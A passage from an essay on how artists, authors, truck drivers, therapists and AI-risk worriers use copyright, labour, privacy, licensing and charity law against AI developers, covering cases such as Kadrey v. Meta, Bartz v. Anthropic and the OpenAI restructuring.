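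She could try to bargain instead. If the illustrators who supply magazine covers agreed on a minimum fee, or agreed to turn down clients who use image generators, they might keep some of the work. But American antitrust law generally treats freelancers as separate businesses, which may not fix prices or organise a boycott. Congress exempted labour, but courts have mostly confined the exemption to employees. In 1945 a federal appeals court doubted that it covered the Dramatists Guild, partly because playwrights did not work for the producers who staged their plays. In 2022 another appeals court let jockeys in Puerto Rico rely on the exemption even though they were independent contractors, but few illustrators would want to test in court whether it covers them too.

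Copyright law offers owners statutory damages. An owner who registered her work in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, without proving any financial loss. This helps someone who cannot show which commissions she lost to a program. Owners can also combine their claims in a class action, which makes a case worthwhile for a law firm even when each owner's share is small. The news publishers suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At $750 each, damages would come to $8.1 billion if the court counted every article as a separate and properly registered work.

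Registration favours organisations, though, because publishers routinely register their work and freelance illustrators often don't. An illustrator who hasn't registered hers has to prove her losses.

Outside court, artists tend to express the worry more directly. Slater describes how more than 1,000 artists released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest a British plan to loosen copyright for AI training. They said the silence represented the effect they expected on musicians' livelihoods. Even so, they were protesting a copyright reform, because that was what the government had proposed.

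### Fair use and the fourth factor

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair use. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* summarises them as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. Under the second, a novel gets more protection than a phone directory. AI developers usually copy whole works, which tends to count against them under the third, but judges can excuse this when the new purpose requires it.

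The fourth factor covers the effect "upon the potential market for or value of" the copied work. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that the harm that counts is people taking the new work in place of the original. A savage parody may destroy the demand for a song without doing any harm that copyright law recognises. The court also said that judges should ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant had done.

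Suppose a romance novelist sells 2,000 fewer copies per year after an AI writing program comes out. A hundred of the lost buyers got the program to recite her book. The other 1,900 bought AI-generated romances that share only their genre with hers.

The first hundred lost sales are ordinary substitution, and any judge would count them. She might also claim the fee the developer would have paid to license her book for training, though judges have found this circular, since the developer owes a fee only if the training was not fair use. The other 1,900 lost sales, which account for most of her lost income, fall under market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of those works copies theirs.

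Market dilution comes up only in answer to a fair use defence. A novelist first shows that a developer copied her book to train its program. The developer pleads fair use, and the court asks what the copying did to the market for her book. She answers that the copying helped build a machine that produces rival books by the thousand. If the judge accepts this, the defence is weaker, and the developer may have to pay for the copying. The rival books remain legal. A novelist whose books the developer never copied cannot make this argument, however many readers she has lost.

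### Two judges in one courthouse

The theory got its first official support in May 2025 from the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress. After collecting thousands of public comments, the Office released a pre-publication report on AI training. The report, which does not bind any court, warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data, including through works in a similar style. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", and *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls the theory new and untested.

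In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. At a hearing on 1 May 2025, Slater reports, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco told Meta's lawyers, "You are dramatically changing, you might even say obliterating, the market" for a person's work.

In his June ruling, he considered three kinds of harm. He found that Llama could not reproduce enough of the authors' books to matter, and he rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular. He found the third, market dilution, "far more promising", according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). Earlier fair use cases involved one new work, or a tool such as a search engine, but a language model can generate millions of works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort.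 He thought famous writers might hardly notice, but the volume of generated works could "very well prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*.

Meta still won. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial because the facts are not in real dispute. Meta had evidence that Llama had not hurt the authors' sales, and the authors had almost no evidence that it would. Chhabria called their showing "so weak that it does not move the needle". According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), any usable evidence of dilution would have sent the fourth factor to a jury. The case was not a class action, so the result bound only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria expected that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win.

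The authors had not raised dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. So in the best-known case about AI and authors' livelihoods, Judge Chhabria, rather than the plaintiffs, made the loss of livelihood important. The authors' lawyers seem to have filtered out this concern, and they had good reason to. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) points out that Chhabria acknowledged no earlier case contained the theory. But it is also possible that the thirteen authors were mainly angry about the copying.

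Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the idea. The plaintiffs complained that the Claude chatbot would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright exists to encourage new works, not to shield authors from competition. At a hearing, he had called the idea that AI would supplant all human work "baloney". Chhabria answered in his own ruling that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books.

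Both sides rely on *Campbell*. Chhabria reads it as saying that substitution is what matters, and he counts a reader who buys a generated thriller as lost to a substitute. Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours broad fair use, reads it as excluding such indirect losses. The statute's wording seems to me to leave room for Chhabria's reading, since it mentions any effect on the market or value of a work.

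His theory has a harder problem with causation. A single novel adds almost nothing to a model trained on millions of texts, so the 1,900 generated romances would have appeared even if the developer had left out our romance novelist's book. They result from copying everybody's books together, but each author sues over her own. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag makes a version of this objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms, though he accepts that some indirect substitution might count.

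### The rulings up to December 2026

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, issued on 29 September 2026, favored the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short case summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. ROSS advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The court treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) said that ROSS had used the material for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly.

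That ruling protects a company from a competitor that copied it but does little for workers. Thomson Reuters had used the same headnotes to train its own AI search product. If that product reduces the need for the editors who wrote the headnotes, they will have no copyright claim, because their employer owns the headnotes. The court also noted that ROSS's program was not generative and only returned passages from existing judgments, so the decision does not settle the question of dilution.

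The largest test is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the Authors Guild and individual novelists. In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Of these, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 supported the defendants and 8 supported neither, and at least 44 discussed dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). In about sixteen months, dilution had gone from a theory that the Kadrey plaintiffs left out of their complaint to one of the main subjects of the biggest case.

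Several of the briefs argue openly about work. A group of entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that the better the company's models got, the "more worried genre fiction authors will become about us substituting for them". On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that copyright law gives Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from her books, even if readers prefer them.

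The federal government also took a side, apparently intervening directly in such a case for the first time, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Department of Justice (2026) told Stein that the United States had a strong interest in whether training is fair use. It called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed" and warned that a ruling against fair use would weaken national security and American competitiveness, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). So the government, too, has brought a larger worry into a case about copied newspaper articles and books. The written arguments were complete by 24 November, but the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.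 He is not bound by the two California rulings or the ROSS ruling.

European courts have had less reason to discuss displacement, because European copyright laws mostly list specific exceptions instead of having judges decide fairness case by case. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, because OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI could comply with such a ruling by buying licences or preventing memorisation, and its models could still write new songs either way.

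The same month, the High Court in London rejected most of the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its central claim, about the model's training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

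### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

In *Bartz*, Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not. Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It agreed instead to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in American history. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

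Anthropic therefore paid for pirating books. Alsup had also approved its practice of buying printed books and scanning them for training, so a developer could have lawfully trained the same chatbot for the price of the books.

The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The amount per book is four times the statutory minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. The authors' lawyers received about $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested, which leaves roughly $2,900 per book before other expenses. An author who splits the money equally with her publisher, the default for most trade books, gets about $1,450.

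To qualify for payment, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier (ASIN) and had to be in one of the two pirate collections that Anthropic downloaded. Its US copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. These conditions and duplicate copies explain most of the gap between the 7 million copies downloaded and the 482,000 books that qualified. Authors who had never registered their books, as is common outside the United States, received no payment.

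Our illustrator would get nothing either, because the developers took her pictures from the web. The settlement payments only loosely match anyone's loss of work. A thriller writer whose style Claude imitates every day gets the same amount per book as the writer of an out-of-print technical guide, and copyright does not protect style in any case. Claude stayed on the market after the settlement, and Anthropic's legal department welcomed the approval by pointing out that the ruling in favour of training still stood.

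Rightsholders had claimed payment for about 91 per cent of the books by the time the settlement was approved. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small or wrongly excluded people, and others opted out and are suing Anthropic separately. The high claim rate is weak evidence of what worried the rightsholders, since almost anyone would accept $1,450. A survey of the same authors before and after payment would be more useful.

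### Would a licence have saved the job?

The Canadian law professor Carys Craig thinks the approach is a mistake. In *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025), she identifies three errors behind it. The first is believing that if something has value, somebody must own a right to it. The second is believing that copying without permission is wrong in itself, although people have always learned by copying. The third is appealing to the image of the starving artist, which has been used for centuries to justify stronger copyrights that mostly ended up with publishers and record companies. She expects the same to happen with AI, and warns that a new property right would be very hard to undo.

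Slater reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If developers can build good models from licensed material, as many artists believe, a company that wants to replace its illustrators will do so with a licensed model. The licensing fees would not make up for the illustrators' lost income. Stable Diffusion trained on more than 2 billion images, and Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when the program became famous. If the company had given its entire value to the artists, they would have received a single payment of about 50 cents per image. With 500 pictures in the training data, our illustrator would have received about $250 towards her $100,000 loss.

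Slater spent fifteen years on Google's policy team, and Google would rather not pay for training data, but this doesn't affect his arithmetic. His figure's weakness is that it divides one start-up's 2022 value equally among all the images. Smaller, more valuable collections could get better-paid deals. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, told Judge Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist.

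*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model, without data on real creators, to argue that payment can make displacement worse. In the model, two creators, one better than the other, sell pictures on a platform such as a stock photography site. The platform also sells pictures made by an AI that it trained on their work. Customers have different tastes, and the AI can match each taste exactly, while a creator's picture suits some customers better than others. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for the AI's. Each creator receives a fixed share of her own sales and has a fixed cost of staying on the platform. If she leaves, the platform loses her training data.

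When the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. Her departure would make the AI worse, so the platform keeps the price of human pictures low enough for her to break even. If the platform must share its AI revenue, her share covers her costs by itself. The platform then has no reason to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human pictures. Customers move to the AI, even though it is no better or cheaper than before.

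The table shows the results of Luo and colleagues' formulas, using the values from their illustrations. Incomes are given before creators' costs, in the model's own units multiplied by 100.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers of the weaker creator, out of 100 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 42.5 | 34.9 | 7.5 |
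| Customers of the AI | 0 | 60.2 | 92.5 |
| Customers who buy nothing here | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker creator's income | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| Stronger creator's income | 3.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 |

With payment, the weaker creator sells nothing but earns about fifteen times as much as she did without it. Customers lose out because human pictures cost more. A creator who feared for her income should be pleased with this result, but one who wanted to keep drawing for people has lost what she cared about.

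The result depends heavily on the creator's threat to leave. A platform with two suppliers needs both, but a developer with 2 billion images from the web would lose very little if one illustrator left, and it often has her pictures already. The developer therefore isn't protecting her sales now, so paying her wouldn't remove any protection. The paper also finds two limits. The weaker creator can regain some sales if customers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, and the payment may be too small to keep her on the platform if it's based on how much each creator's data improves the AI.

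Slater expects licence fees to be too small to matter, while the mechanism in Luo and colleagues' model works only if fees are large enough to replace a creator's sales, so they can't both be right about the same people. The model seems more relevant to contributors on a stock picture site, and Slater's estimate to nearly everyone else. Luo and colleagues agree with Slater that a licence would not keep customers buying from the weaker creator, and I find that part of the case against copyright convincing.

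### Leverage, income and delay

Defenders of the lawsuits can accept most of this and still think the lawsuits are worthwhile. A claim worth at least $750 a book gives an author bargaining power she would otherwise lack, and if enough others join her, they can get a large company to negotiate. In a settlement, they can ask for more than a judge could order, such as limits on imitating living writers by name, though the Anthropic settlement included no such limits.

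Authors and publishers are also receiving about $1.4 billion from Anthropic, which would otherwise have paid them nothing. For a writer who earns little from her books, $1,450 may be a noticeable part of a year's writing income. But it is a single payment for past conduct, and developers have learned to buy the books first.

The evidence that lawsuits delay AI companies is weaker. ROSS closed in 2021, years before any court ruled against it, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A small company may not survive a copyright case. But OpenAI has kept releasing models since the Authors Guild sued it in September 2023, so it is hard to see how the lawsuits have given writers more time.

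If Judge Stein ruled for the plaintiffs and accepted the dilution argument, authors would have a claim whose size depended on how much work they were losing. That would give developers a reason to pay for permission, but not to stop replacing people.

### Hollywood writers had a bargaining table

Screenwriters faced the same technology from a different legal position. They usually write as employees, so the studio owns the copyright in the script, but they can form a union and strike without breaking antitrust law. Novelists own their copyrights but have no right to strike. If people argue on whatever ground their venue accepts, we would expect screenwriters to have argued about pay and credit, while novelists argued about copying.

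The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main issues. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material, so they cannot give a writer a generated draft and pay her the lower rate for a rewrite. They must tell her if any material they give her was generated by AI, and they cannot require her to use AI. None of these terms depends on proof that an AI copied anything.

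The guild and the studios did not settle whether AI could be trained on writers' scripts. The contract only reserved the guild's right to argue later that such training was unlawful. Its protection for jobs also has gaps, because it governs how studios treat the writers they hire but does not set how many they must hire. The agreement ran to 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over the same protections again less than three years after winning them.

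Screenwriters can raise lost work in collective bargaining, but they have also become involved in copyright cases. The guild's western branch joined the AI Coalition for Data Integrity in a friend-of-the-court brief that cites the Copyright Office's report. This would be surprising if writers turned to copyright only because they had nowhere else to complain about lost work. They may resent the copying itself, even though the studios own most of the scripts. A simpler explanation is that the guild bargains only with the studios. It cannot strike against OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not employ screenwriters, but a copyright owner can sue them.

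## Court and regulatory records: privacy, safety and charity law

Copyright law does little to help a truck driver, or someone who fears that AI will escape human control, because developers haven't copied anything that either of them owns. People like them have turned instead to road safety, professional licensing and charity law. In Europe, privacy regulators were among the first officials to act against ChatGPT.

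The records of these disputes show fairly well which arguments succeed, since judges and governors usually give reasons for their decisions. They are much poorer evidence of motive, because lawyers draft complaints to win. A client whose complaint never mentions jobs may still be worried mainly about them.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to PPC Land (2026), it was concerned, as well as about the leak, that OpenAI might have no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users'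 ages.

The Garante's action against ChatGPT looks like a privacy regulator's usual work rather than a cover for larger concerns about AI. It was responding to a real leak, and in February it had taken similar action against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly to protect children. The timing does invite suspicion, because on 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. The letter's reasons included lost jobs and loss of control. No government imposed that pause, but ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks over data protection.

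Italy's data protection authority could only impose privacy conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, ask users their age and run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned at the end of April. An Italian translator who was losing clients to ChatGPT could now fill in a form to object to the use of her personal data, but her clients could keep using it.

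In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. A Rome court annulled both on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in a European country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised this as its European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine.

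The Garante argued that the case should stay in Italy because the violations had already ended by then. Judge Damiana Colla answered that a court would then have to examine the violations before it could decide which regulator had jurisdiction. She upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections to the fine and did not need to rule on the others. Regulators elsewhere in Europe had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

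Three years after the suspension, the Italian case had produced no ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully train ChatGPT on Italians' personal data. PPC Land notes that the Irish company was formed four days after the leak, but the court made no finding about why, and OpenAI may well have planned it earlier. A company, too, can change its venue just by registering an office. Complainants may still succeed on the merits in other countries. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent.

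### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had killed two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, along with correct details about his family and home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR's accuracy rule, which requires organisations to keep personal data correct and to erase or fix what is wrong.

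Defamation is the obvious claim for Holmen, but it can be hard to win over what a chatbot says. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed it. A data-protection complaint about accuracy is free to file and doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody might believe the one about him. Data protection is a slightly indirect ground for his complaint, but it covers the same false sentence that upset him.

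A false statement about Holmen is harder to correct in a language model than in a newspaper's archive, because the model has no entry for him that an engineer could edit. When noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong birth date, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. The Austrian regulator passed that complaint to its Irish counterpart.

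### Keeping a driver in the truck

The Teamsters, the American union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, have tried for several years to keep a human in self-driving trucks. Four of the bills they backed compare as follows.

| Bill | Where it required a human on board | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB 316 (California, 2023) | Self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing regulation was enough |
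| AB 2286 (California, 2024) | Nearly the same vehicles | Newsom vetoed it, pointing to new rules in preparation |
| HB 25-1122 (Colorado, 2025) | Self-driving commercial trucks, with a licensed truck driver | Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, saying it might hold back safer technology |
| AB 33 (California, 2025) | Driverless deliveries to homes and businesses, at any vehicle weight | The Assembly passed it, but the Senate shelved it |

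Supporters of the first bill cited both safety and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). After the veto, Teamsters president Sean O'Brien complained that Newsom would "rather give our jobs away in the dead of night", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. The union argued for AB 33 just as openly on the basis of jobs. In a Teamsters press release (2025), one of its officials told legislators that they had an obligation to support middle-class jobs and that "that's exactly what this legislation does".

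The union's safety argument was not a disguise for its aim of saving jobs. A legislature can pass a law for that purpose, so the union had no need to hide it, and AB 33 itself contained findings about the importance of preserving jobs. Safety may still have been the more useful argument for winning over motorists who don't drive trucks for a living.

The text of AB 33 suggests that concern about delivery jobs helped shape it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025) explains that earlier bills had covered heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash. AB 33 instead covered deliveries, including those by small vehicles that could already operate without a driver. Under the bill, a driverless car would need a human on board to deliver a pizza but not to carry a passenger. Pedestrians have equal reason to fear both trips, but only the delivery trip replaces a delivery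 driver.

The bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, defended that line on safety grounds, arguing that deliveries would put many more driverless vehicles on neighbourhood streets and create more chances for people to be hurt. The bill also told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to study safety and employment, then recommend whether to keep the human operator. A union that cared only about jobs would probably not have wanted a review that might find the operators unnecessary, though the employment question gave the DMV a second reason to keep them.

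Arguing from safety is risky for the drivers. In his veto letter, quoted in Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*, Polis wrote that the bill could "undermine innovation of future technologies that could increase road safety". If self-driving trucks become safer than human drivers, safety will become a reason to allow them, just when the union's members have most reason to fear for their jobs.

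Newsom did address jobs in his 2024 veto message, reproduced in CARB's 2024 summary of the bill, where he rejected the idea that innovation and worker protection must conflict. He also said the bill's backers had turned down several rounds of amendments from his office. But his practical answer was a set of DMV safety rules on roads, test mileage and permits.

### A lawsuit over a missing study

The DMV completed its rules on 28 April 2026, ending California's ban on heavy driverless vehicles. The Teamsters (2026) objected that a change this large belonged in the legislature. They had a point about the DMV's authority, since California law does not let it reject an application because the vehicles would put drivers out of work. The department must approve an application once the company has completed the necessary testing and satisfied the department that the vehicles are safe.

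In August the union's California branch sued, using a procedural rule to make lost jobs legally relevant indirectly. An agency planning a major regulation must first publish a detailed study of the economic effects. In a press release about the suit, the Teamsters (2026) put the threshold at $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. The DMV had estimated the cost at $5.8 million and said the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs in the state, so it did not do the study.

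Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, describes how the union tried to meet the cost threshold for a study of how many jobs the trucks might destroy. To do so, the union had to argue that self-driving truck companies would invest a great deal in California. It put the direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, and almost $576 million with indirect costs, based on what the companies would spend on buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers when they entered the state.

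According to the complaint, more than 200,000 semi-truck drivers could eventually lose their jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's public figure as around 400,000, and Aguiar-Curry had spoken of up to 3 million transport jobs at risk. The range of these estimates suggests an official study would be useful. If the union wins, the court can strike down the rules until the DMV does the study, but the DMV could then adopt the same rules again.

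Testing began despite the suit. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits within days. The union also had a political route. Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, promised to reverse the rules if elected.

Another union, the Service Employees International Union, had more success with a safety bill, though not with the part most likely to create jobs. It sponsored SB 1246, which dealt with driverless cars that block fire engines. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The bill at first required one remote assistant for every five robotaxis. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) reported that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty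 for a fleet of 3,000. Under the original requirement, Waymo would have needed 600 with the whole fleet on the road.

The ratio had a safety case, because researchers had found that one person supervises five to seven vehicles best. Even so, the summary of the law in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists no ratio. The law requires enough communications capacity for remote help, quick dispatch of local technicians and remote drivers who are in the United States with suitable licences, starting in July 2028. The legislature filtered the proposals, keeping the rules about emergencies and dropping the fixed number of workers. It is unclear from the record whether the union cared more about the fire engines or the 600 jobs.

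### Who may call it therapy

Unlike truck drivers, therapists have a state licence that outsiders need in order to compete with them. In August 2025, Illinois used this licensing system to restrict AI. Its law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and bars them from letting AI talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. They may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

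The department that issues the licences said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. Any ban on unlicensed practice does both, because it keeps out competitors as well as unqualified practitioners. Economists have for decades criticised licensing in other fields for limiting competition. The concern for patients' safety had a basis, though, because some chatbots had claimed to be licensed therapists and people in crisis had confided in them.

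The law's reach depends on what counts as therapy. It clearly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist in Illinois. It probably doesn't cover a conversation about a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot, though therapists may be losing clients to such conversations.

### Why a future catastrophe has no plaintiff

People who fear that AI will escape control cannot easily take that fear to an American court. If a teacher in Ohio sued to stop a company from training its next model because she believed that later models may kill everyone, a federal court would probably dismiss her case for lack of standing. Even if it didn't, she would struggle to find a cause of action, because no statute forbids a company from building a dangerous AI.

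Under the Supreme Court's test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the teacher must show that she has an injury of her own, that the defendant caused it, and that the court could remedy it. She fails the first requirement because she shares her injury with all of humanity. The injury also lies in the future, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs in that case were lawyers, journalists and campaigners who expected the government to intercept their calls. They had spent money on precautions, but the court said that doing so to avoid a speculative harm did not give them standing.

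The teacher would also have trouble with the rest of the test. Several companies are building such models, so she can't show that this one will cause the disaster or that stopping it would prevent one.

Two men sued the American government over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. It added that a European organisation ran the machine, so the American government's failure to write an environmental report would not cause any such harm.

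Courts do not always require a high probability of harm. In 2006 another appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because of a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would be expected to get the disease. Many AI researchers would put the risk of catastrophe far higher than 1 in 200,000. But the pesticide estimate came from an accepted method for relating ozone loss to cancer, and there is no accepted method for estimating the risk of human extinction.

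A catastrophe would satisfy the rule on imminence once it had happened, but by then it would be too late for the teacher to prevent it. Her best hope is an official who can act without showing a personal injury. Two officials had that power over OpenAI because its founders had set it up as a charity.

### OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit based in California, with a mission to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control.

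A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state's attorney general enforces this on the public's behalf. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the company. They argued that this control protected the public from a company under pressure to develop AI quickly, and that the charity could not simply sell that control.

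That argument was less of a stretch than calling crop residue hazardous waste, because safe AI was part of the charity's purpose and a danger to safety was therefore a danger to that purpose. A coalition of Californian foundations and non-profits made similar legal arguments, but was mostly concerned that billions of dollars in charitable assets would end up with investors. It wanted the money to go to an independent charity.

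OpenAI dropped the plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025, after talks with both offices. They allowed a revised version to go ahead in October 2025. The safety conditions were these:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
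- A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- The company must give the authorities notice of major changes to its governance, and it promised California to work on reducing risks to teenagers and others.

The power to halt a release goes further than anything the teacher could have hoped for from a judge, but it rests with OpenAI's own committee, not a public official. When the deal closed, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's board was unlikely to overrule the company's often.

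Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, had warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, but his lawsuit alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it a "stretch" to say that he would suffer irreparable harm without an immediate order, according to Fortune (2025), though she was willing to let a jury hear the case. By the trial in spring 2026, Musk was asking for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, Fortune (2026) reported.

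Before testimony began, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," The Durango Herald reported. Even so, Musk told the jury that AI was close to being as smart as any human. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, testified that the first company to build such a system would have a very big advantage, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Outside, protesters denounced both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

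On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the case. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, let alone whether its AI was safe. Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

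The trial shows how little a court record can establish about motive, even when both sides discuss it for three weeks. Musk owned a rival AI company. OpenAI accused him of trying to hire away its staff to build a competitor and argued that this should defeat his claim, but the jury never reached that argument. Musk could have both feared AI and wanted to weaken a competitor. He had asked for the money to go to charity, which counts somewhat in his favour, though a competitor would also benefit if OpenAI lost $150 billion.

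### Two laws that name the danger

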